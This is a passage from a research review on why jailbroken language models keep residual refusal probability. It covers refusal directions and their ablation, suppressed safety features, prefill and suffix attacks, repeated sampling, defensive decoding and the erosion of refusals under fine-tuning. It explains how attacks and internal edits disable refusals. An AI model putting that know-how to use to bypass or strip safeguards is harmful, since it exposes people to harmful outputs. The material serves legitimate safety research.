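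These results are compatible with those of Zhao and colleagues, who measured the harm signal at the last token of the user's instruction. In a jailbreak, that token may belong to the template and come long after the harmful words. The signal can therefore be strong at the request, weak at the end of the prompt and strong again in the answer. A study that measures only one of these positions can't establish whether the model registered the harm.

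### Refusal signals during reasoning

Yin, Leong and colleagues applied their probe to every token of reasoning models' written thinking. In models that often gave harmful answers, such as those distilled from DeepSeek R1, the refusal score rose, stayed high for most of the reasoning, then dropped sharply at the fixed tokens that close it. They call this the *refusal cliff*. Better-aligned models had comparable scores before the closing tokens but little or no drop at the end, so those tokens don't lower the score by themselves.

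Yin, Leong and colleagues conclude that the models intend to refuse and that a few attention heads suppress the intention. Removing the 3% of heads that lowered the score most brought the attack success rate below 10%. Cutting the reasoning short also made the drop smaller and refusals more common. Of the probe studies, this one comes closest to showing a disposition that starts to act and is then blocked. But the obstacle is internal and lasting, which by Handfield and Bird's argument would mean the model lacks the disposition.

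It is doubtful that the high stretch represents an intention to refuse, because the probe may have learned to recognise harmful topics. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) provides indirect evidence for this by measuring how far apart the activations were for replies that ended in refusal and replies that ended in compliance. In all four of the paper's main models, the two groups were well separated at the first token of the reasoning, much closer together through the middle, and well separated again at the end. If the same holds for the distilled R1 models, the score would be high in the middle whether the model went on to refuse or comply. A high score there would suggest that the model recognises a harmful subject, rather than that it is going to refuse.

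The result at the first token is the most relevant to residual refusal probability. A probe on the activation at that token predicted whether the final answer would be a refusal, with an AUC of 0.90 to 0.97 on harmful and harmless prompts together. The AUC was still 0.84 to 0.95 within the harmful or harmless set alone, so the probe can't have relied only on telling harmful topics from harmless ones. The word the model wrote at that position barely predicted refusal, with an AUC of 0.50 to 0.60.

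The probe used the last layer, from which the model computes its logits. Since there are many more logits than numbers in the activation, the full list of logits normally contains almost everything the probe could use. The information that predicts a refusal is therefore in the logits, but it may be spread over thousands of tokens that wouldn't normally be counted as refusal tokens, so a very low residual refusal probability doesn't show that the model has no tendency to refuse.

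Ri and colleagues also found that the outcome is mostly settled early. They cut the reasoning off after its first 20%, sampled eight answers from that point, and measured how much the outcomes disagreed. On their scale, 0 means that all eight outcomes match, and a fair coin would average 0.875. The models averaged below 0.2. Turning the reasoning on changed the majority outcome for at most 30% of prompts. Three of the models became more willing to answer both harmful and harmless requests, and GPT-OSS-20B became less willing to answer either. When the written reasoning switched between leaning towards refusal and towards compliance, the outcome was already fixed in about 74% of cases. A model's written hesitation is therefore poor evidence that it is weighing the harm, though an early decision isn't necessarily a bad one, since many requests are plainly harmful.

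### What a surviving harm signal adds

Suppose a jailbroken model leaves 3% probability on refusal tokens and a well-controlled probe still detects harm. This fits the latent-disposition reading and also the other two, because a model can recognise harm without that recognition affecting the probability of "Sorry".

A model may well recognise harm for reasons unrelated to safety training. The forum post *harmfulness directions in olmo* reports that harmfulness directions from late in the pretraining of an Olmo model had modest effects of the expected sign on its chat version, though directions from after pretraining worked much better. So suppose, with invented figures, that a probe detects harm 95% of the time if the latent-disposition reading is right and 70% of the time if either of the other two readings is right. Someone who started with equal credence in all three should raise their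 credence in the latent-disposition reading from 33% to only 40% if the probe detects harm, but lower it to 8% if the probe finds nothing. Failing to find the signal is therefore stronger evidence than finding it, provided the researchers looked at the right tokens.

A more informative test would compare many requests under the same attack. If recognition of harm keeps some probability on "Sorry", requests with a stronger harm signal should have a higher residual refusal probability, even after controlling for alarming words. None of these probe studies reports both the harm signal and the residual refusal probability for the same prompts.

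Even if this test showed that a model recognises harm, it would not show that the model values avoiding it. The models that Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned to accept harmful instructions kept their harmfulness signal. They apparently still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, but this no longer led them to refuse.

A surviving harm signal can even be evidence that a model doesn't value safety. A pharmacist who fills a forged prescription without noticing may care a lot about patients, while one who notices the forgery and fills it anyway probably cares less. By the same reasoning, complying with CodeAttack, which suppresses the harmfulness signal before the reply, is easier to reconcile with valuing safety than complying with DAN, which leaves the signal active. The latent-disposition reading requires the signal to survive, because otherwise recognizing harm can't be what keeps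 the refusal words probable. But the more clearly a model registers the harm while it complies, the less that recognition seems to affect what it does.

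## What removing or restoring refusal inside the model shows

To test whether recognizing harm keeps "Sorry" probable in a jailbroken model, researchers have to change the model's internal activity. Some have removed parts of that activity to see whether refusals stop, and others have restored activity during a successful jailbreak to see whether refusals return.

### Finding a refusal direction and removing it

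Researchers compute a refusal direction at one layer and one token as a difference between two averages:

r = (average activation on harmful requests) − (average activation on harmless requests)

To add the direction, they add r to the residual stream at that layer. To remove it, they subtract from every activation x the part that lies along r. If r̂ is r scaled to length 1,

x′ = x − (x · r̂) r̂

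For example, if x is (3, 4) and r̂ is (1, 0), then x′ is (0, 4). Making this change at every layer and token prevents the model from representing anything along that direction.

Arditi and colleagues showed this in 2024 in 13 chat models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, all now old. They computed candidate directions from 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, then picked the one whose removal best prevented refusals without disturbing replies to harmless requests. They excluded directions from the last fifth of the layers, where a direction might mainly raise the logit of a word like "I". On 100 new harmful requests, removing the chosen direction cut the share of Llama-3 8B's replies that contained a stock refusing phrase from 95% to 1%. The share that a safety classifier judged safe fell from 97% to 15%. The model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell only from 65.8% to 65.0%.

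As part of their selection procedure, Arditi and colleagues also report each model's average log-odds of the refusal tokens after removal, measured on up to 32 plain harmful requests. Before removal, the refusal tokens had a combined probability of at least 50% on each of these requests. The last column converts these average log-odds into probabilities.

| Model | Log-odds after removal | Probability left on refusal tokens |
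|---|---|---|
| Qwen 72B | −4.2 | 1.4% |
| Llama-2 13B | −4.4 | 1.2% |
| Llama-2 7B | −5.3 | 0.5% |
| Llama-3 8B | −9.7 | 0.006% |
| Gemma 7B | −12.2 | 0.0005% |

Four of the 13 models still put more than 1% probability on refusal tokens after the refusal direction is removed. So in the Qwen and Llama-2 families, a remainder of about 1% during a jailbreak can occur without an active refusal direction. Some of that probability may come from ordinary answers, which can also begin with "I". In Gemma 7B and Llama-3 8B, so little probability is left after removal that a 3% remainder during a jailbreak would be harder to explain without some refusal process, although a strange prompt could raise the figure by itself. A direct test would be to remove the direction during a jailbreak and measure how much the remaining refusal probability falls.

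### A switch, and what might operate it

Adding the refusal direction makes models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous, and declined to list some verbs on the grounds that doing so would be "illegal and unethical". A model weighing harm would have found none in either request. The direction therefore seems to switch refusal on, and the stated reasons look like justifications for a refusal that had already begun.

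The examples could also mean that the direction represents danger, and that adding it makes the model represent yoga as dangerous. Arditi and colleagues leave this open. Their subtraction picks up every systematic difference between the two sets of requests, including their topics. But when Zhao and colleagues reversed the usual answers, adding the refusal direction made models deny that a bomb could cause harm, which supports the switch explanation.

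Even so, a simple refusal mechanism can depend on a sophisticated judgement about when to refuse. Pulling a train's emergency brake always stops the train, and cutting the cable always disables the brake, but neither fact shows how carefully the driver decides when to pull it. Zhao and colleagues found a harmfulness direction separate from the refusal direction, which is some evidence that a judgement about harm comes before refusal.

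Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction from Llama-3 8B, then asked the model which of five requests it should reject. It chose the same three as the original model, including one for instructions on making a Molotov cocktail, but the reasons it gave were no longer coherent. The model could still sort requests even though it no longer acted on the result. It could also still write "I cannot provide instructions" when asked to repeat a refusal, so the removal hadn't simply blocked those words.

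At least one model could also decline without this direction. With the direction permanently removed, Llama-2 7B gave harmful answers to 79.9% of 159 requests when it had no system prompt, and to 22.6% with its default system prompt, which tells it to avoid harmful content. The same prompt made little difference to Qwen 7B.

Arditi and colleagues also tested one adversarial suffix on Qwen 1.8B. On 128 harmful requests, the suffix lowered activation along the refusal direction to about the level of harmless requests, while random suffixes of the same length left it high. The eight attention heads that contributed most to the direction had shifted their attention from the request to the suffix. The refusal signal hardly formed, so the suffix acted more like a fink, which removes a disposition, than a mask, which blocks its expression. Removing the direction from the same model leaves about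 1.2% probability on refusal tokens, so a suppressed disposition wouldn't be needed to explain a similar remainder under this suffix. The result covers one suffix and one small model.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

Later work found that more than one direction can control refusal. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, Wollschläger and colleagues found infinite families of such directions, called "concept cones", in 2025.

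In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal in three chat models from 2023 and 2024. The kinds included refusals of harmful requests and replies to questions that were too vague, needed abilities the model lacked, or treated it as a person. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine similarity between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6.

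Adding any of the 11 directions had much the same effect. The test set had 100 prompts that called for refusal and 100 harmless ones, and unmodified Gemma refused half of each group. With a direction added, it refused 92% to 100% of the first group and 93% to 100% of the second. This is weaker evidence for a shared switch than it seems, because differences between directions can't be seen when the model refuses almost everything. However, Joad and colleagues report a similar trade-off at lower strengths.

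Removing directions gave more varied results. Without the main safety direction, the models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of the vague, unsupported and personal questions. On a pool covering all 11 kinds, removing that direction ended only 1.8% to 14.1% of refusals, depending on the model, while removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 ended 69.5% to 87.1%. The low figures are hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that safety refusals collapsed, since six of the 11 kinds concern safety or content policy. The high figures suggest a large shared component that the average for any single kind captures poorly.

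Joad and colleagues conclude that the directions differ mainly in how the model refuses. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (Khindkar and Povarova, 2026) tested this on ten questions about Gemma-2-9B itself that the model already declined to answer, such as requests for its system prompt. When the direction for harmful content was added, the model usually still declined, but words like "harmful" and "illegal" rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens. Adding random directions of the same size gave 1.13 to 2.16. When the request was harmful, adding the direction for questions about the model had a much smaller effect on wording.

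Removing harm-related features in a late layer also changed how refusals began. Some began with "This is a dangerous request" instead of "I cannot provide instructions". Measuring refusal tokens would miss these refusals, as in Kim and Kim's example.

### Features that other features hold down

*Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (Swain and Dutta, 2026) provides the most direct evidence for suppression. It uses transcoders, which re-express the output of an MLP as a sum of many *features*, each ideally with one recognisable meaning. On any prompt, about 99% of the features are inactive. Some are inactive because nothing in the input drives them. Others are *suppressed*, meaning the input drives them but other active features hold them below their threshold. A suppressed safety feature would be a good candidate for what the latent-disposition reading describes.

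To find such features, Swain and Dutta multiply three quantities:

score = drive × suppression × criticality

*Drive* measures how closely the residual stream lines up with the input the feature responds to. *Suppression* is the total activity of the features with a negative link to that feature, weighted by the strength of each link. *Criticality* is the share of refusals with the feature active that turn into compliance when the experimenters set the feature to zero. The experimenters express drive and suppression as standard deviations above or below the average for the features they validated in that model.

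The interventions are more informative than the score. The score is meant to be high only when all three quantities are high, but it can also be high when two are below average, because the product of two negative numbers is positive. One feature in Gemma-3-4B has below-average drive (−0.72) and below-average suppression (−0.68), yet its score of 0.35 is the highest of the ten features tested under attack in that model. Drive also depends on suppression, because the residual stream already includes what the suppressing features have written to it.

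Swain and Dutta screened 50 candidate features in each of five models of up to eight billion parameters. For between 78% and 100% of the candidates, silencing the feature turned at least one refusal into compliance. Silencing the most critical feature, in Gemma-3-4B, did so for 82.5% of the refusals on which it was active.

They then used an automated attack to rewrite refused requests until the model complied, and compared the features before and after. The table shows the highest-scoring feature they tested in each of three chat models, and the 82.5% feature.

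| Feature | Suppression under the jailbreak | Change in activation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, highest score | 4.0 times as strong | −80% |
| Qwen3-8B, highest score | 3.2 times as strong | −60% |
| Gemma-3-4B, highest score | 2.3 times as strong | −33% |
| Gemma-3-4B, most critical | 0.92 times as strong | +16% |

The attack didn't suppress the most critical feature at all, so a feature can be necessary for refusing plain requests without being the one a jailbreak disables. Across the three models, 20 of 30 features lost activation under attack, and suppression had risen on 19 of them.

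The comparison doesn't show that suppression caused the losses. Rewording can also lower the harmfulness signal, as Chua and colleagues found, which could make a feature less active. In the base model Gemma-2-2B, suppression rose at least threefold on all ten features tested, but only three became less active on the prompt and several became more active. Some of the rise in suppression may therefore come from the longer, more elaborate prompts. Harmless requests rewritten in the same style would have been a useful control.

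A second experiment avoids this problem by leaving the prompt unchanged. Swain and Dutta took requests that a model refused and made the suppressing features eight times as active. The target features lost 42% of their activation on average, and 29% of the refusals turned into compliance. Doing the same to random active features in the same layers lowered the target features' activation by 6% and ended 5% of refusals. Suppression can therefore cause compliance, but the experiment doesn't show how often jailbreaks depend on it.

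### Backup features

Removing a component can understate its importance if another takes over its role. Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, searched Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B for sets of features whose joint removal turned refusals into compliance. Many of the features they found, including 77 of the 110 in Llama, were inactive on the prompts where removing them mattered. Llama answered about 600 of 861 requests when the researchers removed all the features, but only 372 when they removed just the active ones. Some features apparently stay inactive until others are removed, then help to maintain the refusal.

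Whatever these features contribute, most of them aren't a fresh check for harm, so they are weak evidence of a second line of defence or a robust disposition to avoid harm. In Llama, 74% of them became active on system tokens, nearly all of them on the marker that opens every text. That marker comes before the user's request, and information in these models only flows forward, so activity there can't depend on what the user asked.

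Forcing the features on was similarly indiscriminate. At low settings, Gemma's output described meditation as "a serious and potentially harmful practice", and at higher settings Gemma refused to discuss it. Llama produced only stray uses of "no".

Backup features are a concrete example of the compensation that makes the deletion test for residual refusal probability hard to interpret.

### Bringing a refusal back

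If a jailbreak works by suppressing a disposition, removing the suppression should restore the refusal. Swain and Dutta tried this by turning down the suppressing features during successful jailbreaks. The target features became more active, but the refusals rarely returned. They also set single features back to their level on the original request, which restored 27 of 182 refusals (14.8%) in the base model Gemma-2-2B. The table gives four of the ten features. (The silencing figures come from a separate run, which is why one exceeds 82.5%.)

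| What the feature seems to respond to | Refusals ended by silencing it | Activation, refused then jailbroken | Refusals restored by resetting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for confidential information | 85.2% | 92.4, then 12.9 | 10.0% |
| Many kinds of harm | 64.0% | 101.5, then 30.2 | 20.0% |
| Manipulation and deception | 55.6% | 15.8, then 2.9 | 25.0% |
| Nearly every kind of harm | 49.0% | 1.3, then 24.3 | 30.0% |

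Swain and Dutta conclude that refusal depends on many features at once, so losing one can end it but recovering one isn't enough to restore it. That is plausible, but the result for the feature in the last row is odd. The jailbreak had made this feature about 19 times as active, so resetting it meant turning it down, yet it had the highest success rate of all ten. Some of the restored refusals may come from disturbing the model rather than from reviving a safety feature.

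Releasing several features together might work better. Removing the attention heads that promote answer letters restored little refusal in Llama, but Yin, Leong and colleagues had more success in reasoning models when they removed the heads that lowered the refusal score.

*Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* reports a different method that restores refusal far more reliably. For each successful jailbreak, the researchers also ran the plain version of the request, which the model refused. They copied values from the refused run into the jailbroken one, changing one feature at one token each time. At each step they chose the change that should bring the first-token distribution closest to that of the refusal. Llama-3.1-8B needed an average of six to eight changes before its response began the same way as the refusal. Gemma-3-27B needed about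 nine, Qwen3-8B ten and Gemma-2-2B twelve. Two earlier methods usually failed even with 20 changes.

Six changes are very few for a prompt with a hundred or more tokens and thousands of features at each, which shows how close a jailbroken model can be to refusing. But the copied values come from a run in which the model refused, so they add a refusal from outside rather than release one that the attack was suppressing. SafeDecoding similarly gets its refusals from a second model.

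The copied values also may not carry a judgement about harm. The method pairs each token of the jailbreak with a token of the plain request, and random pairing worked about as well as pairing by position or similarity. That would be surprising if success depended on restoring the meaning of particular harmful words.

In one case, a jailbreak got Llama to explain how to acquire firearms illegally. In a middle layer, strengthening a feature that is active after harmful requests and weakening one that is active after requests for code was enough to bring back the first token of a refusal. This looks like a restored judgement that the request is harmful. In an early layer, five changes had the same effect, but they weakened features linked to generic text, newsletters and descriptions of chemical companies, and strengthened one linked to harmless questions. The researchers acknowledge that the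 feature labels may be wrong, but as labelled, these five changes have no obvious connection to harm.

### A value or only a response

A reply that opens like a refusal may still comply with the request. One jailbroken reply in the same work begins "I cannot fulfill your request" and then complies under the heading "Developer Mode Output". A check of 50 full replies from Llama confirmed that the method beat its rivals, but every change was chosen for its effect on the first token.

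Restoring a full refusal would restore a value, in the sense of harm-guided choice, only if the refusal returned because the model's recognition of harm was again affecting what it did. Experimenters could test this by making the same internal changes when the jailbreak contains a harmless request, such as one for a cake recipe. If the model refused that too, the changes would have restored only the refusal response. Adding the refusal direction fails a simpler version of this test because it makes models refuse to discuss yoga. Forcing on Gemma's backup features also fails the simpler version. Neither the copied values nor the reset features have been tested with harmless requests in a jailbreak.

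A more promising intervention would undo only what the attack did. In Qwen 1.8B, for example, an experimenter could redirect the eight heads' attention to the user's request without copying anything from a run in which the model refused. If the model then refused harmful requests but answered harmless ones that sounded equally alarming in the same wrapper, its refusals would depend on how the model itself interpreted the request.

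## What each reading implies for robustness

Few people who use or attack a model can alter its attention heads, so the practical question is whether it still refuses when someone attacks it in a new way, writes the start of its reply, asks the same question a thousand times or retrains it. The three readings imply different answers, and experimenters have tested some of them.

### Predictions and results

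If the latent-disposition reading is right, recognising harm makes the model more likely to refuse, even when the attack succeeds. This effect should appear under any attack that leaves the harm recognisable, and it should produce refusals in any wording. If the lexical-habit reading is right, the effect comes from alarming words and acts on the first few tokens, so an attack can avoid it by leaving out those words or getting past the opening. Further training should also overwrite the habit as easily as it would any other phrase. If the noise reading is right, the leftover probability is the same for a harmless request in the same wrapper, so it can't help predict or prevent anything.

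| Situation | Latent disposition | Lexical habit | Noise | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New attack | Remainder persists if the model can recognise the harm | Remainder vanishes if the alarming words do | Remainder depends on the attack's format | Tested only in part |
| Prefilled answer | Refusal returns as the prefill's hold weakens, mainly for harmful requests | Little refusal after the opening | Same for harmless requests | Tested: some refusal returns, mainly for harmful requests |
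| Repeated sampling | Refusing openings lead to real refusals | Apologies may lead to compliance | As many refusing openings for harmless requests | Tested only for how often models comply |
| Harmless fine-tuning | Refusals mostly survive | Stock refusals fade quickly | No prediction | Tested: stock refusals fade quickly, and so do others |
| New refusal wording, same meaning | Model refuses in other words | Refusals disappear with the words | No prediction | Tested without attacks: most refusals survive |

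The first row has a gap because nobody has tracked residual refusal probability across attacks that use bland wording. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) does provide evidence about bland wording in plain requests. It compared harmful requests from the same benchmark with and without words from a fixed list of alarming terms. Qwen2.5-1.5B refused all of them, while a weaker model, SmolLM2-1.7B, refused 66% with the alarming words and 59% without them. The words had a large effect on harmless requests. Qwen refused 59% of those with alarming words and 8% of those without. A habit that depends only on a short list of words can't explain this pattern, but one that depends on a wider range of suspicious phrasing might.

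Training a model to refuse later in its replies doesn't guarantee protection against other attacks. Zhang and colleagues, who developed the assistant-header defence, tested a version of Gemma-2-9B trained this way against AutoDAN, an attack that disguises requests in fluent text. The attack succeeded 94% of the time, compared with 92% on the original model.

### When the reply has already begun

A prefill can't change what the model computed while reading the request, because later tokens don't affect the computation at earlier ones. But in Kwon's tests, a short affirmative prefill cut refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 3% in Qwen2.5-1.5B and from 100% to 15% in a 14-billion-parameter Phi-3 model.

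Most of the prefill's effect seems to come from the ordinary tendency to continue a text as it began, rather than from suppressing a refusal. When Kwon stopped the early part of Qwen's reply from attending to the prefill, refusals rose from 3% to 24%. Removing the same amount of attention to other tokens left them at 1%. But blocking attention to the prefill also reduced harmful content in the base model, from 64% of replies to 25%, and a suppressed refusal can't explain that drop because the base model has had no safety training.

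Safety training does increase the shift toward refusal tokens. When the cut took probability away from complying words, the chat model scored 0.24 on Kwon's measure of how much of it went to refusal tokens, and the base model scored 0.03. Kwon points out that this shift could be a suppressed refusal returning or just a learned fallback for when the model loses track of what it was saying. The lexical-habit reading would predict the fallback.

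Two other results favour the latent-disposition reading. With a weaker prefill, the model refused 41 requests and complied with 29. A harm probe predicted which requests it refused with an AUC of up to 0.72, while the length of the request and its number of alarming words predicted this hardly better than guessing. Kwon also measured how the model's activations differ between refusing a plain request and complying after a prefill, then added that difference to the early part of prefilled replies. With this change, the model refused 74% of new harmful requests, compared with 0% when Kwon added a random vector of the same size. For harmless requests with the same prefill, refusals rose only from 12% to 18%.

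Earlier attempts to restore refusal lacked this check on harmless requests. The effect of the added activations depended on the request, so they didn't simply turn refusal on. But Kwon's harmless requests were everyday instructions, so the model could still have been responding to alarming language.

### Refusing in other words

Raising the temperature changes how a model refuses, so it is a convenient way to test whether refusals depend on their wording. Howard and colleagues sampled Qwen2.5-7B's replies to harmful requests that it refuses under greedy decoding.

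| Reply | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal with a stock opening | 72.5% | 47.3% |
| Refusal in other words | 23.1% | 45.2% |
| Coherent reply that doesn't refuse | 4.3% | 6.2% |
| Garbled or unclear | 0.1% | 1.2% |

The stock openings lost about a third of their share, but the total refusal rate fell only from 95.6% to 92.5%. If refusing were just a habit of writing "I'm sorry", the total rate should have fallen much further. Three language models judged which replies were refusals. They matched human labels on 45 of 50 replies, and all five errors were non-refusals counted as refusals, so the second row may be somewhat too high. The requests also contained no jailbreak.

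### The argument in reverse

If a 3% probability on "Sorry" shows that a jailbroken model has a good disposition that the attack hides, then the same reasoning implies that the model has a bad disposition that ordinary conditions hide if it complies with a plain harmful request once in a thousand tries.

Such compliance does occur. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports at least one harmful answer for about 42% of 50 harmful requests, each sampled 100 times at temperature 0.8 with no attack. It suggests that alignment may amount to "probabilistic suppression rather than robust behavioral exclusion". Howard and colleagues found that even when a model's greedy answer was harmless, 0.7% to 1.4% of its answers at temperature 2 were harmful.

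A defender of the latent-disposition reading could reply that ordinary conditions show what a model is like, while an attack is interference. This is reasonable, but the evidence for the good disposition is then the already known fact that the model refuses 99.9% of plain requests, and the 3% is unnecessary. The defender also can't dismiss the rare compliance as interference, because it happens in ordinary conditions.

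Chat training teaches models to be helpful as well as safe, and some base models refuse harmful requests before anyone trains them to. So it doesn't help either to attribute refusals to deliberate safety training and compliance to pretraining.

A better reply is that the two remainders may depend on different things. If the 3% on refusal falls when a harmless request replaces the harmful one, it depends on the harm, or at least on the request. The 0.1% on compliance might come from a general tendency to answer any request. In that case, the model has some disposition to avoid harm and a competing disposition to help, but none to cause harm for its own sake. This would break the symmetry between the remainders, but only if experiments with matched requests support it. Even then, a model that helps regardless of harm is dangerous.

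Without such evidence, consistency requires treating both remainders alike, either as noise or as signs of two opposing dispositions.

### One compliant answer is enough

Even if the two remainders were equally good evidence about a model's dispositions, they would have very different consequences. If an event has probability p on each draw, the chance that it happens at least once in n independent draws is

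P(at least once) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

In the earlier worked distribution, "I", "Sorry" and "As" together have 3.85% of the probability. The table treats every other opening as the start of a compliant reply.

| Event | Chance per draw | Draws | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing opening during an attack | 3.85% | 20 | 54% |
| Complying opening during an attack | 96.15% | 2 | 99.9% |
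| Compliance without an attack | 0.1% | 1,000 | 63% |
| Compliance without an attack | 0.1% | 3,000 | 95% |

An attacker who gets a refusal can try again, but a later refusal can't undo a harmful answer. At the 3.85% refusal rate, the probability that the model refuses all of 20 independent attempts is about 5 in 10^29. Even if each draw had only a 0.1% chance of producing a harmful answer, an attacker would get one after about 1,000 draws on average.

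An average compliance rate doesn't show how many requests are at risk. Suppose two models each comply 0.1% of the time across a thousand harmful requests. The first has a 0.1% chance of complying with every request, while the second has a 10% chance on ten of them and none on the rest. An attacker who sampled 1,000 answers per request would expect harmful answers to about 632 requests from the first model and ten from the second. The 42% figure is ambiguous in the same way. It would match a rate of about 0.54% per answer if all the requests were equally easy, but they probably weren't.

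Tests that sample each prompt once or a few times can miss these failures. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports that the estimated failure rate was near zero with few samples and levelled off only after a moderate number of samples. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), judging Llama 3.1 8B on a single reply gave the same verdict as judging it on five replies 98.7% of the time at temperature 0, but only 90.3% of the time at temperature 1.

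An operator can make repeated sampling harder by limiting the number of attempts or using a decoding rule that discards unlikely tokens. The attacker also has to recognise the useful answer among the refusals, which may be difficult if it is technical. None of this protects an open model that the attacker runs on their own computer.

### Protecting the refusals a model already gives

Howard and colleagues' *refusal-gated decoding* protects refusals from unlucky sampling. The software first starts generating a reply greedily and checks after each token whether the text could still be the start of a known refusal, as "I" could. If the text stops matching any known refusal, the software discards it and samples a reply from the original prompt as usual. If the text matches a known refusal to the end, the user receives that greedy refusal.

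The list of known refusals combines a standard set, some handwritten openings and others learned from each model's replies. A variant also uses a classifier on the last prompt token and can skip the check when the classifier predicts the outcome with high confidence.

Across seven models sampled at temperature 2, the method raised the share of greedy refusals that remained refusals from 91.9% to 98.3%. The share of refused prompts that got a coherent non-refusal within ten samples fell from as high as 38.2% to between 1.5% and 11.9%, depending on the model. The median response time for prompts the models answer rose by only between 2.2% and 4.3%.

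The method gives no protection when the greedy reply complies, as Howard and colleagues acknowledge. It therefore doesn't help in any case where refusal has only residual probability. The standard version ignores that probability, so it makes no difference whether refusal tokens had 1% or 40%.

They also tried a *soft gate* that does use the remainder. When the greedy token doesn't fit any known refusal, the software adds up the probabilities of the tokens that do. If the total is at least 5%, it writes the most probable of them and continues the check. The test sets label each prompt as one the model should refuse or one it should answer, and the table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B's replies matched those labels.

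| Test set | Standard gate | Soft gate |
|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | 89.4% | 84.0% |
| XSTest | 90.9% | 88.0% |
| WildJailbreak | 83.8% | 85.3% |

The soft gate improved results on one test set and worsened them on the other two. On JailbreakBench, the standard version answered 86.4% of the harmless prompts. If the soft gate lost none of the correct refusals, it answered at most 75.7% of them. So a probability of at least 5% on refusal-compatible tokens is too common among harmless prompts to be a good sign of harm. All the prompts were plain requests, despite the names of the test sets, so the soft gate's value against jailbreaks is unknown. The 3.85% in the worked example was too low to trigger the gate. A lower threshold would catch that case, but it would also affect more harmless prompts.

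SafeDecoding, which amplifies refusal words, had the same problem more severely. On Llama-3.1-8B it answered only 33.9% of JailbreakBench's harmless prompts, though its expert came from a slightly older version of the model, which may have hurt the result.

Checking the wording also misses refusals that don't use stock phrases. The standard gate failed to recognise 20.3% of Qwen2.5-7B's greedy refusals, though sampling usually produced another refusal. Of 715 such misses across the seven models, only 31 first agreed to help and then declined. Most of the others changed the subject, objected to the request or refused in unlisted words.

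### What fine-tuning leaves

A developer who adapts a chat model to a new task may unintentionally weaken its refusals, as the 2024 work on fine-tuning showed. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, argue that stock refusals are especially easy to lose because a model learns them much as it learns any fixed string. They trained one model to answer harmful requests with a fixed refusal and another with an unrelated sentence. Each model reproduced its sentence almost perfectly within about 100 training steps, even on new harmful requests.

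They also compared the gradients that different replies produce on the weights of the model's output layer. On one batch of four harmful requests, the gradient's size was 58.6 for a fixed refusal, 54.4 for an arbitrary fixed sentence and 7.3 for replies written for each request. A large gradient partly reflects the low probability the model gave the text, so this comparison doesn't show that a reply's content affects how well the reply lasts.

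In the main experiment, which is more direct, the researchers trained base models on 9,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful ones, then on another 10,000 ordinary instructions. They paired the harmful instructions with either stock refusals or replies that explained the harm and suggested an alternative. The table shows how often a judge rated the models' replies to new harmful instructions as harmful.

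| Base model | Safety replies | After safety training | After ordinary training | Increase (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Stock | 49.3% | 74.8% | 25.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Explained | 28.8% | 58.7% | 29.9 |
| Mistral-7B | Stock | 23.9% | 86.5% | 62.6 |
| Mistral-7B | Explained | 10.5% | 70.1% | 59.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | Stock | 41.9% | 79.8% | 38.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | Explained | 35.1% | 60.6% | 25.5 |

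The models trained on explanations were safer at the end in every case. But Qwen lost slightly more safety with explanations than with stock refusals, and Mistral lost almost as much, so the advantage for these two came mainly from starting out safer. Only Llama clearly lost less safety with explanations. When the researchers instead continued Llama's training on school mathematics, its refusal rate fell from 60.6% to 16.2% with stock refusals and from 67.7% to 34.2% with explanations.

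The researchers recommend choosing training replies that the original model finds probable. Within each setting, the less probable the replies, the more safety the model tended to lose, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.67. Across all settings, the correlation was only 0.28. The researchers caution that correlation doesn't show cause.

These results support the lexical-habit reading's account of stock refusals, but they do not show that explained refusals express a value. After ordinary training, all three models gave harmful replies to more than half of the harmful requests, regardless of which replies they had learned. Even a Mistral chat model that gave harmful replies to only 0.06% of requests after preference training gave them to 75.4% after training on ordinary instructions.

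Under harmless fine-tuning, a model's ability to recognize harm lasts longer than its tendency to refuse. In their work on assistant headers, Zhang and colleagues tested a Gemma model that could refuse mid-reply. After 50 steps of harmless fine-tuning, its refusal rate following a 100-token harmful prefill fell from 90% to 10%. For the original Gemma, their probe still flagged more than 99% of such prefills after 1,000 steps.

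### Equal refusals, unequal distance from harm

Two models can refuse equally often and still differ greatly in how easily someone can make them comply. Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues showed this in *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails* (2026) by deliberately training vulnerable versions of three small chat models. Each altered model refuses as reliably as its original in ordinary use, but a small change to the activations in one middle layer makes it comply.

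To compare the models, they define a *Latent Vulnerability Score*, which is roughly

LVS = (harmlessness before the change − harmlessness after it) / log(1 + size of the change)

A second model rates how harmless each reply is. Any negative difference counts as zero, and the reported score is the median over many prompts. A high score means that a small internal change makes the model much less safe. A model that is already harmful scores near zero because it has no safety to lose, so the score makes sense only alongside ordinary refusal rates.

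| Test | Gemma 2 2B, original / altered | Llama 3.2 3B, original / altered | Qwen 2.5 3B, original / altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies to plain requests | 0% / 0% | 2% / 0% | 13% / 5% |
| Latent Vulnerability Score | 0.22 / 0.56 | 0.23 / 0.71 | 0.08 / 0.22 |
| Harmful replies after an optimised internal change | 3% / 54% | 9% / 86% | 48% / 82% |
| Harmful fine-tuning steps to 80% compliance | 10 / 5 | 17 / 5 | 25 / 5 |

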